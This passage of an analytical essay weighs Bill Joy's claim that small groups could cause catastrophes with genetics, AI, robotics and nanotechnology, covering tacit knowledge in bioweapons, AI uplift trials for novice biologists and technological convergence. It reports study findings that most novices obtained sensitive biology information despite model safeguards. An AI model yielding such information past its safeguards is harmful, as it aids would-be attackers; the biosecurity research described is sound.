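The main objection to Joy is that biology takes more than written knowledge. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, argue that people who describe bioweapons as easy to make overlook tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a thing or by watching someone who can. Some of this knowledge could be written down, but nobody has bothered to do it. Much of it is manual skill that a beginner has to gain through trial and error. Some of it belongs to a team, whose members have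 different training and together solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

Some evidence comes from studies of iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer living cells. The teams usually get a good deal of help from senior academics. One student had hoped to do laboratory work as well as computer modelling, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics. A researcher who followed two teams saw long cycles of failed experiments, and found that a standard biological part that worked in one laboratory might not work in another.

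Engineering makes some craft skills unnecessary, but Jefferson and colleagues doubt that this lets anyone do the whole job. Aircraft consist of well-understood, standard parts, yet members of the public cannot build and fly an airliner. In 2009, the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that tacit knowledge was one of the most important barriers to biological weapons, and that well-funded synthetic biologists were deliberately trying to make it unnecessary. The two views are compatible if the barrier is high now but getting lower, and they differ mainly on how fast that is happening.

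The best-known test of the objection is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, a lot of money, its own laboratories and several trained scientists, and its leaders were willing to kill on a large scale. It spent years trying to make biological weapons. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, because they had used a harmless strain meant for vaccinating animals. The sect had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

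Aum had the facilities and staff that Joy thought would no longer be necessary, but still could not make a working biological weapon. This is good evidence that money and some scientific training were not enough in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about the 2020s, when DNA is cheap to order and AI systems can answer technical questions. Jefferson and colleagues list as a "myth" the idea that terrorists want biological weapons in order to cause mass casualties, but Aum's leaders clearly wanted them for that purpose.

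Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, cite the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, as proof that individuals are willing to attack with biological agents. But the FBI blamed the letters on a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have had the training and equipment that an outsider lacks.

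The danger from new technology depends heavily on whether past attackers lacked ability or motive. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity and weakness of past bioterrorism mostly to technological limits. On this view, many people and groups would try to cause a catastrophe if they could, so any technology that makes it easier is very dangerous. The same technology would add much less risk if hardly anybody wanted to cause one.

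### The bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker

Martin Rees, the British astronomer, and Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, bet on this question. Rees had predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that it would begin by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with $400 going to charity.

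Rees's reasoning was much like Joy's. Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, quotes Rees as expecting that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. Rees was thinking of terrorist groups and of "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses. He thought governments would enforce rules on biotechnology about as well as they enforce drug laws.

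In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), which the two wrote together, Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe. He said complex plots also tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance. He added that pessimists get credit for seriousness, which encourages predictions of doom, and that any very specific kind of disaster that has never happened before is unlikely. Rees answered that one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world. They agreed that rare, extreme events account for much of the harm from pandemics.

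Pinker's argument works better against terrorism than against accidents, because hardly any biologists want to start a pandemic but one could still start by accident. Rees and Pinker mention the many hundreds of laboratories that study or modify dangerous pathogens, and the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, which began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory.

Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. A natural pandemic would not count, so the bet depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men immediately agreed to wait, because they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

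In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The rule came from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The question closed with the answer "No", so Pinker won under that rule.

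Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, had objected a few weeks earlier that this would be the wrong result. He said that most of the 11 agencies had never taken a position and were unlikely to, that the Chinese agency was very unlikely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and that Public Health England no longer existed. He thought the rule tested whether officials would speak up more than it tested where the virus came from. Rees told him that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the chance at 60 percent. In *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) defended the rule because a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, but agreed that winning would not settle the scientific question.

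Other careful forecasters disagree with both of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* (2026) reports that the latest poll of superforecasters favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as two years before. The blog's author had bet on that outcome and won $250,000.

The result of the bet does little to test Joy's premise, whichever origin is right. If the virus escaped from the institute in Wuhan, it came from a large, state-funded laboratory with professional staff. That would be strong evidence about accidents in established laboratories but weak evidence about small groups with only knowledge. If the origin was natural, the bet counts against the highest estimates, because at a risk of 9.5 percent a year, 18 years without a disaster would happen only about one time in six. But at Righetti's estimate of 0.15 percent a year, it would happen 97 percent of the time, so 18 years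 is too short a period to distinguish a very small risk from a moderately small one.

### Uplift on paper and in the laboratory

AI could weaken the objection from tacit knowledge by giving beginners an adviser as good as an expert. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from using an AI system. The first warnings came from written tests. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

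In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices, since a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to somebody who doesn't know what to ask. They gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

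The comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so people were sometimes making the answers worse. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The results in a real laboratory were quite different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, all participants worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour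 sessions, on tasks that imitate parts of the process of making a virus. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range for this estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

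The trial gave good evidence that the models of that summer had no dramatic effect on the whole sequence, but so few people finished that it cannot rule out a fairly large one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The participants' habits help to explain why the two studies differ. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do manual tasks. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. The models also made mistakes with the more technical choices, and novices could not always tell. These findings fit what Jefferson and colleagues had written about tacit knowledge. However, more than half of the internet group mastered a basic laboratory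 skill that experts had thought hard to learn without a teacher, which does not fit that account.

Joy had expected the barrier to disappear as biology moved onto computers. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest he was largely right about the part now done on computers. The rest was still a serious barrier for novices in 2025.

### What an old trial can show about new models

METR notes that four new leading models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial. By the end of 2026, all the models used in the trial are well out of date, so the AI group's result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. A current model may make fewer mistakes, interpret photographs better and require less skill to prompt. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. They also tested general chatbots, not AI systems that design biological sequences.

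The internet group's result will stay useful for longer because it does not depend on any AI model. It shows how hard the work is for beginners, which experts had disagreed about and mostly underestimated. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. If a later trial repeats the same tasks with newer models, researchers will have a baseline.

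A real attack would also be harder than the trial's tasks in other ways. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials or work in secret, and did the steps separately without ever having to combine them. But a determined person would have more than eight weeks and could start with more training. Novices may not be the main people to worry about. In the 2026 system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic reported a trial of biologists with doctorates. Their written plans for a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though the assessors did not consider even the best plan fully workable.

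The risk of a catastrophe would probably rise by a smaller factor than people's ability to cause one. Righetti considered a future AI system that let an extra 10 percent of people with science and engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the number of capable people would rise about elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly risk would rise only sevenfold, to about 1 percent. His reviewers put the yearly risk at 0.6 percent. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would about double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

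AI developers cannot wait for such trials, since they often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. They set thresholds in advance and add safeguards when they judge that a model has reached one. In 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel kinds. In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

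These judgements do not measure what a small group could do in a laboratory. Developers may reasonably treat a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is, because safeguards take months to build. METR recommends having safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are necessary, and running large trials about twice a year. The trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, which is little for companies that train leading models.

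### Who has access to each technology

Joy's premise treats genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as equally open to small groups. They are not, and AI differs from all three.

| Technology | What a small group can get now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Published research, ordinary equipment, DNA made to order | Practical skill, and often a team |
| Robotics | Commercial drones and robots | Factories to make them in huge numbers |
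| Artificial intelligence | Paid access to leading models; copies of released ones | Capital to train a leading model |
| Nanotechnology | Nanoscale materials | Molecular machines, which nobody has |

Genetics fits the premise best. Sequencing the first human genome was part of a $3 billion project, and by 2021 sequencing one cost less than $1,000. Baum and Wilson noted in 2013 that anyone could order custom DNA strands online for several thousand dollars. None of this needs anything as rare as enriched uranium, and the equipment has many innocent uses, so it attracts less notice than a nuclear programme would.

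Training a leading AI model takes so much capital, mostly for chips and data centres, that only a few companies and governments can afford it. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Anyone can then copy the weights for almost nothing and rent the hardware to run the model. Users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. METR points out that a company that keeps its weights private can tighten its safeguards after a worrying trial, but nobody can recall weights that are already public. Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough is therefore wrong about training a leading model but close to right about using a published one. A small group would still have to use the model for something else, such as making a pathogen, to kill people on a large scale.

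A few people can buy drones and do serious harm with them. To cause harm on a global scale, they would need huge numbers of machines and therefore large facilities, which knowledge-enabled mass destruction is not supposed to require. Robots that built more robots could change this, but only for people who already controlled a whole industrial system.

Molecular nanotechnology has no users today, so both N in the formula and the yearly risk from its misuse are zero. Joy's premise is a forecast about who would have assemblers if somebody invented them. That would depend on whether the inventors sold them freely, kept them secret or built in limits on what they could make.

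## How progress in one technology speeds the others

Joy thought small groups would become dangerous partly because computers would take over much of biologists' work. He was already assuming that progress in one technology speeds up another, and his third premise extends this assumption to all the technologies. If that premise is right, forecasters who study each technology separately will expect the dangers later than they arrive.

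People usually call this convergence. They use the word for at least three things, and not all of them make the four technologies more dangerous together than separately.

### Three meanings of convergence

Sometimes one field supplies tools to another, as when biologists use AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Sometimes one advance improves several fields. Cheaper computing, for example, helps anyone who reads DNA, controls a robot or trains an AI model. And sometimes engineers combine two technologies in one product. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 combine genetics with nanotechnology by enclosing a genetic message in tiny particles of fat.

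The link between two technologies adds the least risk when the same outside factor, such as cheap computing, speeds up both. Their dangers may arrive close together, and governments may struggle to deal with both. But neither technology makes the other more dangerous, so the total risk is roughly the sum of the two separate risks.

Combining two technologies can create more danger than the two pose separately, because some dangers require both. For example, a program that designs microbes cannot infect anyone without a machine to make the DNA, and that machine needs a sequence to work from.

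With shared tools, much depends on whether the help goes both ways. Suppose two technologies have reached levels x and y, and each would grow at a rate r by itself. Each also gets some help from the other, in proportion to the other's level:

dx/dt = r x + b y

dy/dt = c x + r y

In the long run, both technologies grow at the rate r + √(bc). If r is 10 percent a year and b and c are both 5 percent, they grow at 15 percent a year and double every 4.6 years instead of every 6.9. If either b or c is zero, the long-run rate is still 10 percent, however strong the other link is.

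A one-way link can still matter if the technologies would grow at different rates on their own. If one grows at 30 percent a year and speeds up another that would otherwise grow at 5 percent, the slower one eventually grows at 30 percent too, but the faster one does not speed up. Technologies can therefore exceed the fastest one's original growth rate only if they speed one another up in a loop. Real technologies cannot be reduced to a single number, so the model is only a guide to what to look for.

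### Which technology speeds which

In this table, the technology on the left helps the one at the top. "Nanotechnology" means today's nanoscale materials and manufacturing, because nobody has built a molecular assembler that could speed up the other technologies.

| | Genetics | Robotics | Artificial intelligence | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Genetics** | – | Weak: experimental robots with living muscle | Weak: biological data for training models | Moderate: structures made of DNA and protein |
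| **Robotics** | Moderate: automated laboratories | – | Weak: data from physical tasks | Moderate: handling of materials in chip factories |
| **Artificial intelligence** | Strong: protein and genome design | Strong: control of robots in unfamiliar situations | – | Moderate: design of chips and proteins |
| **Nanotechnology** | Moderate: delivery of genetic medicines | Indirect: chips and sensors | Strong: chips | – |

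The ratings are rough judgements. "Strong" means the technology at the top would be far less advanced without the help, and "moderate" means the help works but has changed only part of the field.

### Proteins and genomes designed by AI

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a competition to predict shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

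AlphaFold did not replace laboratories. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about 50 years, and a predicted shape does not tell a biologist everything the protein does in a living cell.

Later programs went from predicting proteins to designing them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one, RFdiffusion, that generates new protein structures to meet the user's requirements. Some AI-designed proteins are very different from any known natural protein but still work in experiments.

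Designing a whole genome is harder because the genes have to work together. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They released a first version of the paper in September 2025. Their models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, work somewhat like chatbots but write DNA instead of text. The training data included more than two million phage genomes. As a template, the researchers chose a phage that has only 11 genes and that biologists have studied for decades.

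The models generated thousands of genomes, from which King and colleagues picked 302. They managed to build 285, and 16 of these (5.6 percent) produced working phages. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the template phage, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do. This might eventually help doctors treat infections that resist antibiotics.

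Random changes would have had a far lower success rate than 5.6 percent. In this phage, a mutation that alters a protein is fatal about one time in five, so the chance of surviving 30 such mutations is about 0.8^30, or 0.1 percent. Of the 42 designs with 25 to 50 such mutations, 11 worked, or 26 percent. The models had evidently learned a good deal about which changes a genome can tolerate.

Still, all 16 designs that worked were at least 93 percent identical to a known phage, and designs closer to a natural genome tended to work more often. Seven of the 16 had also picked up accidental changes while the researchers were making the DNA or growing the phages, and some of these changes were essential.

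People chose the template and the host, and decided how to filter the models' output. They wrote their own program for finding the genes because none of six widely used programs could find them all. Then they assembled the DNA, grew the phages and tested them.

The result is strong evidence that AI can speed up genetics, but weaker evidence about pandemics. A phage with 11 genes is much simpler than many viruses that infect people, and a human virus also has to deal with an immune system. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory confirmation, but warns that the barriers between designing something and making it are falling.

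The use of AI to design genetic material is still a small field. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes scientific literature, counted 88 documents on it. Of these, 42 were about gene editing and only eight were about whole genomes or chromosomes. Eight of the 88 were patents, so most of the work is academic.

### Robots in laboratories

Faster design speeds up a whole project only if the other steps keep up. If design takes up a fraction f of the time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

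1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If design takes half of a project's time and AI makes design 100 times faster, the whole project becomes not quite twice as fast, because building and testing still take as long as before. For biology to keep up with AI, laboratory work has to get faster too, and robots might make this possible.

In 2009, Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about which genes produce certain enzymes in baker's yeast. People had to bring it supplies and remove its waste, and they confirmed its conclusions by hand. In 2024, Jacob Rapp, Bennett Bremer and Philip Romero reported on a system in which an AI program chose a protein, robots made and tested it, and the program used the result to choose the next one. They ran the system four times to find enzymes that tolerate more heat. Each run found one that was stable at temperatures at least 12 °C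 higher than the starting enzymes, after testing less than 2 percent of the possible combinations.

In the 2024 experiment, people chose the goal, the test and the pieces of DNA that the robots could combine. Automated laboratories work best on tasks like this, which use small volumes of liquid and produce a result that a machine can read. They are much less useful when an experiment fails for an unknown reason or needs an unusual procedure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the newer systems for protein engineering as "increasingly closed" cycles, which suggests that people still take some part in them.

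Automation could also make practical skill less of a barrier. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices struggled with manual work even with AI to advise them, and a robot would do that work instead. But a laboratory full of robots is expensive, and its owner can check what customers order. Small groups would benefit most if such laboratories became cheap or their owners did not check orders.

AI has also improved robots. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model that had learned from text and pictures on the web as well as from recordings of robots at work. It succeeded at 62 percent of tasks in situations that the robot recordings did not cover, compared with 32 percent for the previous model, RT-1. Robots have improved since, but the comparison shows how much the web data helped. The recordings took a lot of human labour, since people had to steer 13 robots over 17 months to produce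 about 130,000 demonstrations. A better model also does not make motors or batteries cheaper.

### DNA structures and computer chips

Genetics has given nanotechnology a way to build very small objects. In 2006, the computer scientist Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of viral DNA into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, including a smiling face. He designed more than 200 short strands that each stick to particular places on the long one and pull it into shape. In this method, called DNA origami, a person mixes the strands and the structure assembles itself as the mixture cools.

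In 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine in which proteins designed on a computer assemble themselves into a particle that carries pieces of the virus. The vaccine combines computing, genetics and nanotechnology.

Drexler suggested in 1981 that protein engineering could eventually lead to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule. DNA origami and designed proteins are steps in that direction, but they are still far from assemblers. Each structure forms according to a fixed design and cannot follow new instructions to make a different product, let alone a copy of itself. So far, genetics has sped up modest forms of nanotechnology but not the kind in the catastrophic scenarios.

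The link from nanoscale manufacturing to AI has had much larger effects. William Bainbridge and Mihail Roco, the National Science Foundation officials who led the NBIC workshop, emphasised this link and pointed out in *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (2006) that some transistors on chips were already only 50 nanometres wide. Smaller transistors allow more calculations for the same money and electricity. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, and today's large models could not exist without such chips.

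How much credit nanotechnology deserves is debatable. Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades before anyone called their work nanotechnology, and they carve patterns into silicon instead of building structures up from atoms. Better chips also explain only part of the progress in AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Calculations per dollar on the kind of chips AI uses had grown only about 1.3-fold a year. Most of the growth in computing came from other sources, mainly higher spending.

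AI in turn helps to design chips. Google reported in 2021 that an AI system could arrange the parts of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months, though other researchers disputed the comparison. Better chips then make better AI possible, but this cycle is slow because chipmakers need years to build and equip a new factory, however quickly AI finishes the design.

### Four-way convergence or a hub

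The table has twelve possible links, each showing how much one of the four technologies speeds up another. Only three are strong, those from AI to genetics, from AI to robotics, and from nanoscale manufacturing to AI.

All three involve AI, so the pattern looks more like a hub with AI at the center than a four-way exchange. Genetics and nanotechnology do help each other directly. Rothemund, for example, needed no AI to fold DNA. But robotics helps the others fairly modestly, and genetics contributes almost nothing to robotics. AI also strongly helps genetics and robotics but gets only weak help back. AI and chips are the only pair in which one strongly helps the other and gets more than weak help in return.

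In the simple model above, a hub technology can bring the others closer to its own rate of progress, but they do not speed it up much in return. AI could therefore greatly speed up genetics and robotics, within the limits set by laboratories and factories, without all four technologies accelerating one another. Monitoring AI would give the most useful early warning of this.

Patent citations offer one way to check which technology helps the others most. A technology that helps many others should attract citations from many fields. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) counts the fields, other than a patent's own, that later cite it, and includes genetic engineering and nanotechnology among its comparison groups. These citations show how widely an invention spreads, but not how much it speeds up other fields.

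### Garreau's Curve

Garreau thought that the four GRIN technologies shared a hub and were all improving exponentially, along what he called "The Curve".

He started from Moore's law. In 1965, the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on the cheapest chips was doubling about every year, and people later turned this into a rule that computing power doubles every 18 months. Bradley (2007), in *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, reports Garreau's figure of nearly 30 doublings by then, and 30 doublings would be about a billionfold increase.

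Garreau also traced The Curve back through evolution and history. *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* (Thompson, 2007) lists some of the intervals: 4,000 years from writing to the Roman Empire, then 1,800 to the Industrial Age, 169 to the moon landing and 20 to the Information Age. The intervals get shorter, but Garreau chose the milestones. People remember more events from recent times, so almost any such list will seem to speed up towards the present. The list also does not measure how well any technology performs.

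Bradley, a biologist, objected that only information technology had objective data to support The Curve. He added that Garreau had interviewed few of the scientists who do everyday laboratory work and know how long even modest discoveries take. He expected genetics to change people through many small steps.

He was slightly too strict about the data, because figures for DNA sequencing already existed. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. It halved about every 14 months on average, faster than Moore's law. The fall was very uneven, with the cost dropping about 400-fold between 2008 and 2012, when new machines came in, but only two- or threefold between 2015 and 2022.

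Cheaper sequencing has not sped up everything that depends on it. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. The decline continued even as DNA sequencing became much cheaper in the last part of that period.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) provides a broader test. It sorts almost all US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimates how fast each improves. The estimates range from 1.9 percent a year, for some devices for treating skin, to 228.8 percent, for some network software. At the lowest rate, a technology takes about 37 years to become twice as good. Most of the fastest-improving technologies are software. The rates are inferred from patterns of citations between patents, not measured directly, but a range this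 wide is hard to reconcile with the idea that all technologies improve along a single curve.

Bradley's objection therefore holds up well. Information technology has improved exponentially for a long time, and DNA sequencing did so in bursts. Robotics and nanotechnology have no comparable record as whole fields, and even Forethought's figure for robot factories, which has them doubling every year, is a projection.

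### Attempts to measure convergence

If fields are merging, their researchers should increasingly work together, cite one another or file patents that span several fields. Most early studies were about nanotechnology, because its supporters had made the largest claims.

Joachim Schummer, a philosopher of science, published one of the best-known studies of collaboration between disciplines in nanotechnology in 2004. He examined about 600 papers from nanotechnology journals in 2002 and 2003 to see how often people from different disciplines wrote together. He found no special pattern of collaboration. Physicists, chemists and engineers all did work they called nanotechnology, but mostly within their own disciplines.

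Meyer and Persson, in *Nanotechnology-interdisciplinarity, patterns of collaboration and differences in application*, had come to a different conclusion, finding that an exceptionally high share of the field's publications crossed disciplinary boundaries. *Locating Nanotechnology Among the Disciplines* falls between the two views, concluding that nanotechnology draws on many disciplines but that many other sciences do too, with mathematics as the main exception.

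These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a paper can draw on several disciplines even if all its authors belong to one. But convergence is a change over time, so a high share of such papers at one point in time does not show it. To show it, researchers would have to measure the same fields in the same way over many years.

Evan Michelson, in a chapter of Bainbridge and Roco's book, proposed five signs of convergence: government spending, university programmes, alliances between firms, firms' moves into new fields, and patent citations. He took his patent figures from others, including Roco, who counted 6,400 nanotechnology patents in 2002, about 31 percent of them in molecular biology or drugs. Patents that mentioned the atomic force microscope, an instrument for examining surfaces at the nanoscale, rose from about 100 in 1994 to over 600 in 2003. Michelson admitted that this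 rise alone did not prove convergence and that a thorough study of citations had yet to be done.

His other signs, government funding and university programmes, have the more basic problem that policy can produce them. If a government pays for research that joins two fields, universities will set up programmes to do it, whether or not the fields would have come together without the money.

Newer methods can handle more data. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (2025) uses networks in which one link can join three or more technologies, rather than just two as in an ordinary network, which suits claims about a group of four. *AI-Enhanced Multi-Dimensional Measurement of Technological Convergence through Heterogeneous Graph and Semantic Learning* (2025) analyzes meaning as well as links. But companies patent for commercial and legal reasons, and much important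 work is never patented, as CAS's count for genome design shows.

Roco has proposed a formula of his own. Roco (2020), in *Principles of convergence in nature and society and their application*, gives an "innovation index", I, for a project that brings fields together:

I ~ k S² O / T³

S is the size of the area the project draws on, such as the number of disciplines. O is the ratio of output to input, T is the time one cycle of the work takes, and k is a coefficient. Halving T makes the index eight times as large. But k depends on S and on outside circumstances, so the formula could fit almost any result, and it is more a statement of what Roco values than a measurement.

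### Whether convergence was an observation or a goal

The NBIC report made very large promises. The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence* mocks one contributor who foresaw "a golden age" and another who described the division of labour in verse, including the line "The Nano people can build it".

Schummer's more careful criticism was that officials had presented their own goal as a fact about science. In 2001, Roco and Bainbridge wrote that physics, chemistry, biology, materials science and engineering were converging on the same principles and tools at the nanoscale. Schummer replied that the idea of atoms and molecules as building blocks was nearly two centuries old, and that the disciplines had since developed different theories about them. Sharing instruments had not merged the disciplines either. Many of them had adopted X-ray diffraction, for instance, while they were growing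 further apart.

He also thought the word was misleading. Two things converge only if they eventually meet, so anyone who says disciplines are converging now is making a forecast. Where disciplines go depends on what scientists want to do, and nobody had asked them. An official who controls research money can make such a forecast come true, but then it is really a plan. By calling it a fact or an opportunity, the official avoids a public argument about whether the plan is good.

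This seems too strict about the word, since researchers can measure whether two fields are getting closer without assuming that they will ever meet. But Schummer was right that Roco and Bainbridge had not measured this before announcing the result.

Roco and Bainbridge do not seem to have answered him directly. They gave their fullest defence in the 2006 book, before he made the argument in this form. They insisted there that the NBIC fields "are in fact progressively merging", apparently at an accelerating rate. Their main reason was that the important parts of cells, chips and nerves are all nanoscale, so tools from one field can work in another. They distinguished this merging from the ordinary growth of mixed subjects such as biochemistry, which they considered small by comparison.

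Their examples show that tools cross between fields, and the link from nanoscale manufacturing to chips has proved as important as they said. But the examples do not show that the fields were merging into one, because a biologist can use a chip without knowing how to make it.

Roco later moved closer to Schummer's description. In 2020, he defined convergence as "a strategy for reaching a shared goal in a system" and called it purpose-driven, which makes it something people decide to do. He also added AI to the four NBIC fields, and listed AI, nanotechnology and digital technology as three technologies useful for almost any purpose.

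The dispute matters less for Joy's premise than for the NBIC programme, because the premise requires only that progress in particular technologies speeds progress in others. AI can make it easier to design a virus even if biologists and computer scientists never form a single discipline, and the danger is the same whether or not an official planned the connection. Advances in AI do speed genetics and robotics, and advances in chips speed AI, but the evidence for most of the other links is much weaker.

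## Whether nanotechnology and robotics belong on the list

The case for including nanotechnology and robotics in GRAIN is weaker than the case for genetics and AI. Nobody has built the kind of nanotechnology that Joy feared. Millions of robots exist, but most of what Joy feared from them comes from their intelligence, which he counted as part of robotics and GRAIN lists separately as AI.

### How nanotechnology changed its meaning

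Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer, used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining. Drexler used it in the 1980s for his proposed assemblers, and *Engines of Creation* made this the popular meaning.

Chemists, physicists and materials scientists then began to call their work nanotechnology, and governments funded it under that name. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates US government funding, defines the field largely by size. Its definition covers research at the atomic, molecular or macromolecular level, on a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (National Research Council, *A Matter of Size*, 2006). This includes transistors and the fine powder in sunscreen, though neither builds anything.

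By 2003, Drexler was calling his goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians in Washington thought they were funding Drexler's machines, not stain-free "nano-pants". The magazine sided with Drexler and had little way of knowing what the politicians thought. But because "nanotechnology" had two meanings, money could be raised for one kind and spent on the other.

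Including nanotechnology on the list can also make it look like a more immediate catastrophic risk than it is, because some nanoscale materials are harmful. In 2008, Craig Poland and colleagues found that long carbon nanotubes, injected into the abdomens of mice, caused inflammation like that from asbestos. In 2022, the European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white pigment that contains some nanoparticles, as a food additive because its scientists could not rule out damage to DNA. These particles cannot replicate, so the harm depends on how much factories produce and how much people breathe in or swallow. Regulators can therefore treat it much like other chemical hazards. The harm from these materials has no bearing on whether assemblers are possible.

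### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. *Engines of Creation* had drawn him to nanotechnology, and he became a leading advocate of a national research programme. But he came to believe that assemblers were impossible, and that talk of their dangers could make the field lose its public support.

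One of Smalley's arguments in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001) was that a single assembler would be too slow to be useful unless it copied itself. At a billion atoms a second, it would take about 19 million years to make a mole of material, which for carbon is 12 grams. Drexler and several colleagues replied that their designs placed only a million atoms a second, and that a diamond-like machine running a thousand times faster would overheat and fall apart. The slower rate strengthens Smalley's point, because a single machine would then need 19 billion years. Useful production would require enormous numbers of machines, either as free-living replicators or as fixed parts of a factory.

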